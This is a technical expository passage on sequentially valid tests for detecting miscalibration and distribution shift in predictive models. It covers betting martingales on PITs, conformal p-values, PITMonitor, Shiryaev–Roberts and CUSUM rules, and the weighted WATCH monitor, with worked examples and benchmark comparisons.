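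Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, developed this idea for weather forecasts. Their main strategy fits a beta distribution to the past PITs by maximum likelihood and uses its density as the next bet. The family has only two parameters but covers the tilts, humps and U shapes that commonly appear in PIT histograms. They also tried kernel density estimates, which smooth the past PITs without assuming a family. These can take any shape but may be zero where no PIT has fallen yet. A single PIT there would reduce the capital to zero, where it would stay. They therefore keep a share 1/t of the capital out of the bet in round t, and they don't bet in the first ten rounds. In simulations, their tests had power comparable to existing tests, which require a fixed sample size.

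A sequential test can also find errors that a test at the end of the period would miss. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a new model whose forecasts are too low in the first half of a year and too high in the second, so the errors may cancel out in the full year's PITs. A bettor's wealth could have reached the alarm threshold of 20 by June, and the alarm would stand even if the bettor lost money later.

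Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, found such episodes when they tested monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Simple models, such as one that predicts no change, were mostly well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict several economic variables from their joint past, tended to be overconfident. They failed most clearly during the financial crisis in the United States and during the rise in euro-area inflation after the pandemic. At some forecast horizons, the sequential test also found faults in another model, which tests on the full sample did not consistently detect.

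Many of those forecasts looked several months ahead, so neighbouring PITs could depend on each other even if the forecasts were right. For forecasts two days ahead, one bettor can bet on odd days and another on even days to deal with this dependence. But raising the alarm when their average capital reaches 20 no longer guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, because neither capital is a martingale for someone who sees both. Arnold and colleagues prove that a corrected rule is valid for forecasts h steps ahead. It averages the highest capital each of the h bettors has reached so far, and raises the alarm when this average reaches 20 · e · ln h. The threshold is about 38 for two steps and 135 for twelve.

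The tests by Arnold and colleagues use only the PITs, so they test whether each PIT is uniform given the earlier ones. The unfocused forecaster from the first section would pass, because its PITs are uniform and independent. A bettor who also uses the inputs can do better. In the two-group example with equal groups, a bettor who chooses slope 1 for input 1 and slope −1 for input 0 gains 0.043 nats per label, although the pooled PITs are exactly uniform. *Bet on Features* (2026) develops a test of this kind for models that output only a quantile. The bettor bets that outcomes fall below this quantile too often or too rarely, and can adjust the stake to each case's features.

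### Errors that linear bets miss

If the PIT density ρ is symmetric about 0.5, the average PIT is 0.5, so the expected factor of the bet 1 + ε(u − 0.5) is 1 for every slope ε, just as it is for a correct model. The expected log factor is negative for any nonzero slope, so a bettor who keeps to one slope slowly loses money. This is a serious weakness of the bet, because forecasts that are too narrow or too wide often produce symmetric PIT histograms.

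Hallberg Szabadváry fills the gap by replacing the line with a parabola,

b(u) = 1 + ε(6u² − 6u + 1).

The expression in brackets is the shifted Legendre polynomial of degree 2, which integrates to zero and equals 1 at both ends of the interval and −0.5 in the middle. With ε = 0.5, the bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 at the ends and by 0.75 in the middle, so it profits from overconfident forecasts, whose PITs pile up at the ends. With a negative ε, the bet profits from forecasts that are too wide. When Hallberg Szabadváry simulated PITs that were symmetric but concentrated near 0 and 1, the linear strategy's capital shrank while the quadratic strategy's capital grew exponentially.

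The grid operator's overconfident forecast has a standard deviation of 2 GW instead of 3 GW. Its PITs diverge from uniform by 0.22 nats, which equals the divergence of the true distribution from the forecast, so an ideal bettor would reach a wealth of 20 after about 14 days. The parabola with ε = 0.5 gains 0.08 nats a day and needs about 38 days. No linear bet with a fixed slope makes money on average.

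The quadratic bet, by contrast, can't detect a tilt, because its expected factor is exactly 1 if the density of the PITs is a straight line, as in the two-group example. A monitor therefore needs both kinds of bet. The product of a linear and a quadratic bet still integrates to one, so a bettor can combine them in a single function.

Hallberg Szabadváry compared the options on conformal p-values from wine-quality data. When the wines changed from red to white, the final capital was about 10³⁹ for linear bets, 10¹⁰ for quadratic bets and 10⁵² for products of the two. The change in this dataset was mostly a tilt, but adding the parabola still helped. The gain in detection speed was more modest. In a second experiment, where a model trained on white wines then met red ones, combining the bets reduced the median delay before the capital passed 100 from 86 labels to 83. For a threshold of one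 million, the delay fell from 165 to 141. On shuffled data, where there was no change to detect, the products lost more capital than linear bets, ending at 10⁻¹⁴ rather than 10⁻⁸.

### Losing capital while nothing is wrong

Eliades and Papadopoulos (2021), in *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales*, prove that if the PITs or p-values are uniform, using the same betting function every time drives the capital to zero, unless that function is the constant 1. Each bet multiplies the capital by a factor with expected value 1, so by Jensen's inequality the expected logarithm of the factor is negative if the factor varies. For example, always betting 1 + (u − 0.5) against a correct model loses about 0.045 nats per outcome on average, which halves the capital about every 15 outcomes.

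The Simple Jumper loses more slowly because part of its money is in the account that doesn't bet, but redistribution keeps moving money from that account into the losing ones. In a simulation by Vovk, its capital fell to 0.0114 after 1,000 outcomes from a correct model. If the model then fails, the capital must grow by a factor of about 1,750 to reach 20. Even an ideal bettor starting from 0.0114 would need about 490 labels in the 80% version of the two-group example, instead of 200.

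The simplest remedy, topping up the capital whenever it gets too low, breaks the guarantee because the bettor receives money she did not win. In earlier work, Eliades and Papadopoulos kept the capital from falling below a small threshold and found that the test was no longer valid. Their new strategy, called Cautious, tracks the capital of an imaginary bettor who bets in every round. The real bettor bets only if the imaginary one's capital has recently grown by more than a chosen factor from a low point. The test stays valid because this decision depends only on past rounds. The real bettor loses less in quiet periods but misses the first gains after a change.

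The Mean Jumper's floor of 1/4 limits the loss but does little to shorten the delay before an alarm. One of its four Simple Jumpers always has a capital of 1, so the other three must total 79 before the average reaches 20. Averaging over jumping rates can still help by including a rate that suits the change. In one ordering of the wine data, a strategy that averaged five rates ended with more than 10^10 times as much capital as the same strategy with J fixed at 0.01.

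Another remedy is to keep most of the capital in reserve and release a small fraction of the reserve for betting in each round. In *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, Vovk (2021) tested this on 10,000 zeros and ones in which the share of ones rose from 10% to 40% halfway through. He released 0.1% of the reserve per round, spread over many simple bets. The capital ended near 10¹⁹⁵, compared with 10²⁵⁶ for a strategy that was given both shares and the time of the change.

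Under all of these strategies, the bettor still doesn't know when the change will come, so she in effect has to divide her capital of 1 among all possible dates. If the right date gets a thousandth of it, she must make up ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, which takes an ideal bettor about 460 labels in the 80% case.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure removes this handicap by investing a new unit of capital in every round and raising an alarm when the total value of the investments reaches c. If the forecasts are right, each unit invested keeps an expected value of 1, so the total after n rounds has an expected value of n. The average time until the first false alarm is therefore at least c rounds. CUSUM, a related procedure, raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor of c from its lowest point since the last alarm, and it has the same guarantee. Both work with any test martingale whose capital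 stays positive.

This guarantee is weaker than Ville's. With daily outcomes and c = 365, the average wait for a false alarm is at least a year, but an operator should expect some false alarms over many years. In return, a long quiet period before the change no longer leaves the monitor with losses to recover. In *Testing randomness*, Vovk notes that many people consider Ville's guarantee too strong for detecting changes. An operator who can easily investigate a false alarm may prefer the weaker guarantee, while one who would have to withdraw the model after an alarm has more reason to keep the 5% limit.

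## What if the model was miscalibrated before anything changed?

Suppose the grid operator's forecasts have been too narrow since the day she installed the model, with a standard deviation of 2 GW when the true value is 3 GW. An ideal bettor raises an alarm after about 14 days, although nothing has changed. The alarm is justified because the PITs are not uniform, but it is little help to an operator who already knew the model was imperfect and wanted to detect changes.

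A test can also detect smaller faults, but it takes longer. If the PITs have density 1 + 0.1(u − 0.5), each of the histogram's ten bars holds between 9.55% and 10.45% of them, which few people would worry about. An ideal bettor still reaches a capital of 20 after about 7,200 labels. Most trained models probably have errors at least this large, so a good test of uniformity will reject most of them if it runs long enough.

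The operator can either recalibrate the model first, so that the PITs are uniform until the data change, or leave the model alone and test whether the distribution of its PITs stays the same, whatever its shape. Both methods compare each new outcome with earlier ones by rank.

### Ranks and conformal p-values

Observations are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the next. The difference between exchangeability and independence hardly matters for an infinite sequence because, as *Retrain or not retrain* explains, de Finetti's theorem implies that an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences of independent draws.

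To test exchangeability, the operator gives every observation a score, using a rule that she fixes in advance. The score might be the error y − ŷ of a point prediction ŷ, or the PIT. The conformal p-value of the newest observation is the relative rank of its score αₙ among all n scores so far:

pₙ = (number of scores below αₙ + θ · number of scores equal to αₙ)/n,

where θ is a random draw from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and αₙ counts as equal to itself.

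If the data are exchangeable, the p-value is uniform whether or not the PITs are, because it depends only on their ranks. Suppose the first four PITs are 0.31, 0.62, 0.45 and 0.88, and the fifth is 0.70. Three of the earlier PITs are smaller, so the p-value is (3 + θ)/5, which is 0.68 for a draw of θ = 0.4. Five PITs have 120 possible orderings, all equally likely under exchangeability, and the fifth PIT takes each rank in 24 of them. The p-value therefore falls in each fifth of the interval from 0 to 1 with probability 1/5, and θ spreads it evenly within that fifth. Squaring all five PITs would change their distribution but not their ranks, so the p-value would stay the same. Successive p-values are also independent under exchangeability, because the rank of the newest PIT is independent of the order of the earlier ones.

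A bettor can therefore bet on conformal p-values as she bets on PITs, and her capital is a conformal test martingale. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the data are exchangeable.

### Repairing the calibration first

The same ranks can produce forecasts. *Nonparametric predictive distributions based on conformal prediction* (Vovk, Shen and colleagues, 2017) computes a p-value for every possible value y of the unknown label. If the p-value rises from 0 to 1 as y increases, it can serve as a distribution function, called a conformal predictive distribution.

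The computation is easy if the score is the error of a trained model. Suppose the operator has 19 past errors and a point forecast of 30 GW for tomorrow's peak. If 15 of the errors are below 3 GW, the probability of a peak of 33 GW or less is (15 + θ)/20, where θ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the probability lies between 0.75 and 0.80. With more past errors, θ has less effect.

A score works only if the p-value never falls as y rises. For least-squares regression, Vovk and colleagues prove that ordinary residuals meet this requirement if the new input's leverage, its influence on the fitted line, is below 0.5. Studentised residuals, which rescale each residual according to its leverage, always meet it.

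The score can also be the base model's own PIT. The repaired distribution function at y is then roughly the share of past PITs below F(y). About 29% of the overconfident model's PITs fall below 0.2, so the repair raises the probability of demand below the model's original 20th percentile from 20% to about 29%.

Under a conformal predictive distribution, the PIT of the actual outcome is its conformal p-value, so it is uniform for exchangeable data no matter what was wrong with the base model. If the operator adds every new outcome to the reference data, betting on these repaired PITs is the same as running a conformal test martingale. Her two options then lead to the same test, but the repair also improves her forecasts.

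The repair works only on average over the inputs. In the two-group example with equal groups, the repair would change almost nothing, and a later change in the mix of groups would still make the PITs non-uniform.

### PITMonitor

Farran's PITMonitor leaves the forecasts as they are and tests whether the PITs are independent draws from one unknown distribution. When a new PIT arrives at time t, the method takes four steps:

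1. Rank the PIT among all PITs so far and compute its conformal p-value.
2. Bet on the p-value with the histogram strategy from the previous section, using one invented value per bin. Call the factor that this bet pays eₜ.
3. Update the capital to Mₜ = eₜ(Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), where M₀ = 0 and wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)).
4. Raise an alarm if Mₜ is at least 20.

The weights wₜ deal with the unknown date of the change by dividing the bettor's capital of 1 among many accounts, one opened each day. The account for day t receives wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) = 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so the deposits are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. Today's factor multiplies both the money already in the accounts and today's deposit, which gives the recursion in step 3. A program therefore only has to store the total. After day t, the bettor still has 1/(t + 1) in reserve. The sum Mₜ + 1/(t + 1) is a test martingale that starts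 at 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over all time.

Late accounts start with very little money. The account for day 2,501 starts with 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ and would have to grow 125-million-fold to trigger an alarm by itself. That takes 18.6 nats of evidence instead of the usual 3.0, though accounts from the days just before also contribute.

After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change happened. For every possible date, it uses the p-values between that date and the alarm to compute a Bayes factor for a histogram with unknown bin probabilities against a uniform distribution. The estimate is the date with the largest Bayes factor.

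### A comparison with seven other detectors

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, a synthetic regression benchmark from the Python streaming-data library river. He trained a neural network on 10,000 points to predict normal distributions, then generated 10,000 test streams, each with 2,500 points before the change and 2,500 after it. The change was abrupt, gradual over 500 points, or local. Local changes first affected part of the input space and then expanded in abrupt steps. PITMonitor used 100 bins and a 5% false-alarm limit, and river's seven drift detectors ran with their default settings.

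The table gives the share of streams in which each detector raised its first alarm after the change, followed by the average delay in points.

| Detector | False alarms | Abrupt | Gradual | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
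| HDDM_W | 90.5% | 9.4%, 15 | 9.4%, 46 | 9.4%, 586 |
| EDDM | 91.3% | 8.7%, 344 | 8.7%, 562 | 1.6%, 1,759 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 2.9%, 16 | 2.8%, 172 | 2.8%, 656 |
| PageHinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 6 | 0.4%, 70 |

PITMonitor's false alarm and detection rates add up to 100%, so it detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. Four of the other detectors raised false alarms in at least 90% of the streams. Default settings and a crude conversion of errors into zeros and ones for some detectors may have contributed to this.

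ADWIN, which compares averages over a window of adaptive length, beat PITMonitor on every measure. But its false-alarm guarantee covers a single window, not the whole stream, so its 0.9% false-alarm rate could rise over a longer period. Detectors that track the size of a model's errors can also miss a change that makes the predicted spread wrong without affecting accuracy. None of the three scenarios isolates that case, where a calibration monitor should have the greatest advantage.

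The estimated dates missed the true ones by an average of 1.2 points for abrupt changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For local changes the average error was 1,839 points, because the estimate tends to fall in the strongest phase of the change rather than at its start.

PITMonitor also raises alarms when calibration improves. If the standard deviation of demand fell from 3 GW to 2 GW, the operator's overconfident model would become correct, and its PITs would change from a U shape to a flat histogram. Farran recommends checking the PIT histogram after an alarm to see whether calibration improved or worsened. Seasonal miscalibration can also trigger alarms. If a model's predictions are too narrow every winter and too wide every summer, its PITs do not come from one fixed distribution, so the 5% limit does not apply, even if the model performs the same from year to year.

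### How evidence fades after a change

Conformal tests with a growing reference set have another weakness. Observations made after a change join the reference set and make later ones look less unusual. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. In their illustration, the reference set holds 400 standard normal values when the mean of the stream rises by one standard deviation. The first shifted value exceeds 76% of the reference values on average, so its expected p-value is 0.76. The expected p-value falls to 0.63 after 400 shifted values have joined the set, and to 0.54 after 2,000.

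*Retrain or not retrain* shows the effect on real data, using about 1,100 white wines followed by 1,599 red ones. One of the martingales grew quickly after the switch to red wine but stopped growing roughly 900 red wines later, when red wines were no longer unusual.

The number of labels seen before the change limits the total evidence available after it. With m reference values from before the change and k from after it, the p-values' departure from uniformity shrinks by the factor m/(m + k). For small shifts, the capital's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of this departure. Summing (m/(m + k))² over all future k gives about m, so the whole future stream provides only about as much evidence as m labels at the initial rate. When the mix in the two-group example moves from 50% to 80%, the initial rate is 0.015 nats per label. If this happens after 100 labels, even an ideal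 bettor can expect to gain only about 1.5 nats in total, half of the 3 nats needed for her capital to reach 20.

A long quiet period before the change therefore limits contamination, but it also fills PITMonitor's histogram with thousands of uniform p-values. The histogram then takes longer to reflect a new pattern, and the evidence may fade before the bets adapt. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram periodically.

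### A fixed reference set with a safety margin

Comparing new observations only with a fixed set of n old ones, the obvious remedy, can cause false alarms. The old set differs by chance from the distribution it came from, and with enough new observations a bettor can profit from the difference. With 100 reference values, the average p-value of new data from the same distribution typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03. If the average is 0.53, an ideal bettor gains 0.005 nats per label and raises a false alarm after about 600 labels. In simulations by Shaer and colleagues, this naive test's false alarm rate exceeded its 5% limit even with large reference sets.

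They solve the problem by charging the bettor for the uncertainty. Let p be the share of reference scores that are no larger than the new score. The bet is

b(p) = 1 + h(p − 0.5) − |h| · ε, with ε = √(ln(2/d)/(2n)).

An algorithm adjusts the slope h after every observation. The margin ε comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − d, the distribution function of the reference sample is within ε of the true one everywhere. When this holds and nothing has changed, the average p-value is within ε of 0.5, so the term h(p − 0.5) is at most |h| · ε on average, which is exactly the amount subtracted in the bet.

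Because of the charge, the test can detect only shifts that move the average p-value more than ε away from 0.5. For d = 0.05, ε is 0.061 with 500 reference values and 0.030 with 2,000. In the two-group example, a rise in the share of input 1 from 50% to 80% moves the average PIT from 0.50 to 0.55. The test normally needs at least about 740 reference values to detect this shift, so 2,000 are enough but 500 are not, no matter how many new labels arrive. Even with 2,000, the charge offsets most of the 0.05 difference, so an ideal bettor needs about 1,300 labels instead of the 200 she would need if she knew the old distribution exactly.

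In return, the evidence does not fade, and Shaer and colleagues prove that the test eventually raises an alarm with probability one if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than the margin. Standard conformal test martingales have no such general guarantee.

They compared the test with a standard martingale on simulated normal data, using 1,000 reference values. The new test detected immediate, delayed and gradual shifts in the mean faster. They also ran both tests on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, using the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities as the score. The new test was better with at least 500 clean reference images. With 100, the margin was so wide that the new test lost its advantage.

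The 5% limit on false alarms now holds only for reference samples that are not too unusual. A sample may fall outside the margin with probability d, and the theorem does not limit false alarms when it does. The overall chance of a false alarm can therefore be as high as 0.05(1 − d) + d, which is 9.75% for d = 0.05 and 14.5% for d = 0.1, the value used in the simulations.

### Using the exact odds of the next rank

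Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, remove both the margin and the condition. The n reference values divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and the rank of a new observation is the number of the gap into which it falls. The bettor doesn't know how much probability each gap contains, but she learns about it from every new observation. If nothing has changed, the exact probability that observation t falls into gap j, given all earlier ranks, is

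(1 + number of earlier new observations in gap j)/(n + t).

This is the law of a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one ball of each of n + 1 colours, and after every draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. With four reference values there are five gaps, so the first new observation exceeds all four with probability 1/5. If it does, the second also exceeds them with probability 2/6, and if both do, the third does with probability 3/7. A naive test therefore overstates how surprising a run of high values is, because the reference values may have been low by chance.

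The bettor states her own probabilities for the next rank, and her capital is multiplied by the ratio of her probability for the actual rank to the urn probability. If she assigns the top gap a probability of 1/2 and its urn probability is 2/6, an observation in that gap increases her capital by 50%. If nothing has changed, this ratio has an expected value of exactly 1 for any distribution of the data. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the random draw of both the reference sample and the stream.

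Kuang and Xia bet on two features of the ranks. The order bet gains when new observations tend to be higher or lower than the old ones, and the dispersion bet gains when new observations fall too often in the tails or in the centre. A portfolio splits its capital equally between the two bets. The table shows how many observations each method needed to detect 80% of changes. The first three rows use normally distributed data with 1,000 reference values. The others use CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, with only 20 to 50 reference images.

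| Change | Order bet | Portfolio | Shaer and colleagues | Growing reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 1 SD at once | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Mean rises by 2 SD after about 4,000 observations | 113 | 111 | 147 | 167 |
| Mean rises by 0.03 SD per observation | 44 | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| Corrupted images, n = 20 | 28 | 40 | over 5,000 | 176 |
| Corrupted images, n = 30 | 23 | 28 | 3,757 | 61 |
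| Corrupted images, n = 50 | 20 | 26 | 94 | 40 |

The order bet was the fastest single method in every row, and its lead over the test with a margin was largest for small reference sets. Some of its lead over the growing reference may come from larger bets, because Kuang and Xia capped the slope at 0.5 for the growing reference and at 1 for their own methods. When the change was symmetric, such as a rise in the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, the order bet and both older methods missed almost every change within 1,000 observations. The dispersion bet and the portfolio detected nearly all of them.

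Kuang and Xia also found that the test with a margin can raise too many false alarms. On fair coin flips with no change, it raised an alarm in all 5,000 runs, compared with 3.4% of runs for the order bet. The cause is the problem with jumps described in the first section. Each new flip ties with about half of the reference flips, and the method counts ties as smaller values, so the average p-value is 0.75 instead of 0.5. Breaking ties at random, as in the randomised PIT, would bring the average back to 0.5. In their simulations with normal data, the method's false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

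Even with exact odds, the evidence fades. The expected payoff of a bet shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), almost exactly as it does with a growing reference set, because the urn adapts to the new data. Kuang and Xia prove that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Even an endless stream, which reveals the new distribution completely, adds nothing to what the bettor knows about the old one. So no test that keeps false alarms below 5% for every distribution can be more powerful than the best test that compares the reference sample with a known new distribution. For a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in the mean of normal data, the chance of detection is at most 26% with 100 reference values, 72% with 500 and 99.8% with 2,000. An operator who expects small changes should therefore collect a large reference sample before she starts monitoring.

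### Accepting occasional false alarms

Replacing wₜ with 1 in PITMonitor's recursion gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure from the previous section, which detects late changes faster but no longer keeps the 5% limit. If the alarm threshold is c and the procedure restarts after each alarm, it raises at most one false alarm per c observations on average in the long run.

*Retrain or not retrain* measured how much faster Shiryaev–Roberts detects a change than a conformal test martingale on the wine data, with 1,000 white wines for calibration followed by 1,000 red ones. The score was the error of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The median delay was 70 wines for the martingale with a threshold of 100, and 64 for Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of one million. The gain was small because the change came early, before the martingale had lost much capital. After a million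 observations without a change, the Simple Jumper's capital is typically about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, which is too low to recover in any practical amount of time.

For the period in between, the paper proposes a CUSUM rule whose threshold rises with time. It raises an alarm at observation n if the capital has grown by a factor of at least 4n from its lowest point. In simulations without a change, it raised an alarm within a million observations in about 0.8% of runs. The rule becomes faster than a fixed threshold of 100 on the Simple Jumper's capital after roughly 900 observations.

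The paper combines these rules into two retraining schedules. Both divide the training data into three parts, run a separate martingale for each part, and trigger retraining only when at least two of the three martingales raise an alarm.

- **Variable schedule.** The operator retrains when two martingales reach 100 or two Shiryaev–Roberts statistics reach one million. The time to a false alarm is hard to predict. For a single statistic it averaged 1.1 million observations in simulations, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000.
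- **Fixed schedule.** The operator plans to retrain after a million observations and does so earlier only if two martingales reach 100 or two CUSUM statistics reach 400,000. The chance of retraining early without a reason is at most about 3%.

The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of alarm rule. The martingale's median delay was 70 wines when the score was the random forest's error and 199 when it was the forest's PIT. The fastest score, which needed 29 wines, was the distance from a wine's chemical measurements to those of the nearest wine in the training set. This score doesn't use the labels, so the alarm would have been the same even if the model had predicted the quality of red wines perfectly.

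## How can a monitor tell harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones?

A test of exchangeability can raise an alarm over any change that affects its score, even a harmless one such as the shift towards young adults in the sepsis example. To avoid such alarms, an operator can work out how the scores should change if only the inputs changed, then test the new scores against that expectation.

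### Reweighting the source data

Let p(x) be the density of the inputs in the source and q(x) their density in the target. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) turns averages over the source into averages over the target, because for any function h

∫ h(x) q(x) dx = ∫ h(x) w(x) p(x) dx.

Covariate shift does not change how the label depends on the input, so the same weights also work for quantities that involve the label, such as PITs and prediction errors. In the two-group example, the share of observations with input 1 rises from 50% to 80%, so each source observation with input 1 gets weight 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each one with input 0 gets weight 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

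The operator usually has to estimate the ratio w(x), but needs only unlabelled inputs to do so. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds that an input x comes from the target are proportional to w(x). With 1,000 inputs from each distribution, about 500 source inputs and 800 target inputs equal 1, so a good classifier gives an input of 1 odds of 800 to 500, or 1.6, of coming from the target.

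Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses these weights to keep prediction intervals valid after a covariate shift. An ordinary conformal interval ranks the new score among n source scores and gives each of the n + 1 scores an equal share. The weighted version makes the shares proportional to w. If there are ten source observations, five from each group, and the new input is 1, the total weight is 5 · 1.6 + 5 · 0.4 + 1.6 = 11.6. The new observation's share is then 1.6/11.6 ≈ 14%. Its score is unknown and could be the largest. A 90% interval can leave out at most 10% of the total share, which is less than 14%, so it has to cover the whole line. This probably explains why the weighted method in the engineering benchmark gave no interval for 85% of the inputs.

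### Weighted p-values

The weighted conformal p-value uses the same shares to rank a new observation once its label is known:

p = (weight of lower scores + θ · weight of equal scores)/(weight of all scores),

where the new observation counts among the equal scores and θ is again a uniform random draw. Suppose the score is the PIT, and the source PITs are 0.7 and 0.9 for input 1 and 0.2 and 0.4 for input 0. A new observation with input 1 has a PIT of 0.8. Its ordinary p-value is (3 + θ)/5, and its weighted p-value is (2.4 + 1.6θ)/5.6. For θ = 0.5, the weights lower the p-value from 0.70 to 0.57, because a high PIT is less surprising when most inputs equal 1.

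To see why the weighted p-value is uniform, suppose you know all n + 1 observations but not which one came from the target. If it was observation i, its input contributes q(xᵢ) to the likelihood and every other input contributes p(xⱼ). The likelihood is therefore w(xᵢ) times a product that is the same for every i. Under covariate shift, the labels also contribute the same factor for every i. The probability that observation i came from the target is therefore proportional to w(xᵢ), which matches its share in the ranking. The argument fails if the label's dependence on the input has changed or if the weights are wrong, and a bettor may then be able to make money.

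With a large source sample, the weighted source PITs in the two-group example have the density

0.5 · 1.6 · [1 + (u − 0.5)] + 0.5 · 0.4 · [1 − (u − 0.5)] = 1 + 0.6(u − 0.5).

The target PITs have the same density, so the weighted p-values are uniform and a bettor can expect no gain from them, no matter how many labels arrive.

Yet the base model is now miscalibrated, since 12.7% of outcomes, rather than 10%, fall above its 90th percentile. A shift counts as harmless under the weighted monitor if the reweighted source data still predict the target scores. The operator can then correct the forecasts using the weighted source PITs, which she already has. Their distribution function, 0.7u + 0.3u², maps the model's 0.9 to 0.873, so the corrected forecast puts the right probability, 12.7%, above the model's 90th percentile. If she keeps issuing the original forecasts, she also needs a monitor that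 bets on the unweighted PITs.

A shift that is harmless in this sense can still make the forecasts less accurate. In the earlier example with three inputs, the model's excess log loss grew fivefold. Reweighting the source data predicts this increase, so the weighted monitor would not raise an alarm.

### How WATCH combines two martingales

WATCH, the monitoring system by Prinster and colleagues, applies weighted p-values to a stream in which a shift may begin at any time.

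1. The main martingale starts as an ordinary conformal test martingale. Its score measures the model's error, for example the distance between a label and its point prediction.
2. A second martingale uses only the inputs. Its score is an input's distance from its nearest neighbour.
3. When the input martingale passes a preset threshold, WATCH stops adding observations to the reference set and begins to estimate the density ratio with a classifier. It updates the estimate as new inputs arrive.
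4. From then on, the main martingale bets on weighted p-values, and the same weights adjust the model's conformal prediction intervals.
5. WATCH raises an alarm if the main martingale reaches its own threshold.

Both martingales average five Simple Jumpers with jumping rates from 0.0001 to 1. Together they suggest a cause:

| Input martingale | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No change detected |
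| High | Low | Covariate shift that the weights can handle |
| High | High | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

This diagnosis is a rule of thumb. Label shift, as in the clinic example, can make both martingales grow, and an operator using the table would then wrongly diagnose an extreme covariate shift. The last row is also unreliable if the input score doesn't pick up a change in the inputs. In the two-group example, every input has an exact duplicate in the data, so all the nearest-neighbour distances are zero and the input martingale cannot detect the shift from 50% to 80%. WATCH would therefore never start using weights. With enough source labels, the main martingale would raise an alarm on the PITs, and the operator would mistake a pure covariate shift for a concept shift.

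### Mild and severe shifts in experiments

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three tabular datasets about medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors. They used a third of each dataset to train a neural network and a third as reference data. In the first experiment, they changed only the inputs, after 500 of 3,000 test observations. For medical spending, they drew more young and well-educated people, whose costs are easier to predict. The standard 90% intervals then covered more than 90% of outcomes, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted intervals became narrower and kept their 90% coverage, and the weighted martingale stayed below its threshold. The results were similar for bike rentals, where the shift was toward colder, windier days, and for superconductors, where the features shifted in a more complex way.

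Further experiments used corrupted images of handwritten digits (MNIST-C) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10-C). The harmless shift was a mixture of clean and mildly corrupted images. On the digits, the weighted martingale raised an average of 7.3 unnecessary alarms, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary one. On the objects, the averages were 12.2 and 34.3. At the highest level of corruption, where an alarm was desirable, the weighted martingale was also faster, with an average delay of 130 images instead of 170. At the lowest level, it was slightly slower (188 images instead of 176) and missed slightly more alarms.

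The image results are weaker evidence than the tabular ones. Prinster and colleagues mixed corrupted target images into the weighted method's reference data to improve the estimated weights, so the two martingales did not start from the same information. Some of the reduction in unnecessary alarms may come from this mixing rather than from the weights.

### When the limit on false alarms holds

Ville's inequality requires the weighted p-values to be independent as well as uniform. The first four versions of the paper claimed independence for any data distribution, which is false. Prinster and colleagues found the error when they used the language model Claude Opus 5 to review their theory, and the fifth version adds an assumption called bag sufficiency. Under this assumption, once you know which values have occurred so far, their order does not help you predict the next one.

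Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they are equal, the third is another fair flip. If they differ, the third repeats the second, so the order of the first two matters. Even with exactly correct weights, the expected third p-value is 1/12 higher or lower than 0.5, depending on whether the second p-value was above or below 0.5. A bettor who knows this gains 8.3% on average in the third round, although the hypothesis under test is true.

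Bag sufficiency allows a shift to depend on which values have occurred but not on their order, which rules out many time series. Tomorrow's temperature, for example, depends more on today's than on last month's. WATCH tests a hypothesis that satisfies bag sufficiency, because under it all observations are independent and the inputs have one distribution before adaptation starts and another afterwards.

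WATCH also departs from the theorem by using a fixed reference set once adaptation starts. Chance errors in that set can cause false alarms, as in the naive test of the previous section. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires either a fresh reference set for every new observation or a source sample large enough for its errors to be negligible. The error was probably small in the tabular experiments. The reference sets held at least 5,800 observations, and an ideal bettor could typically gain only about 0.2 nats over 2,500 labels from a chance error in their average rank.

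### Wrong weights and missing overlap

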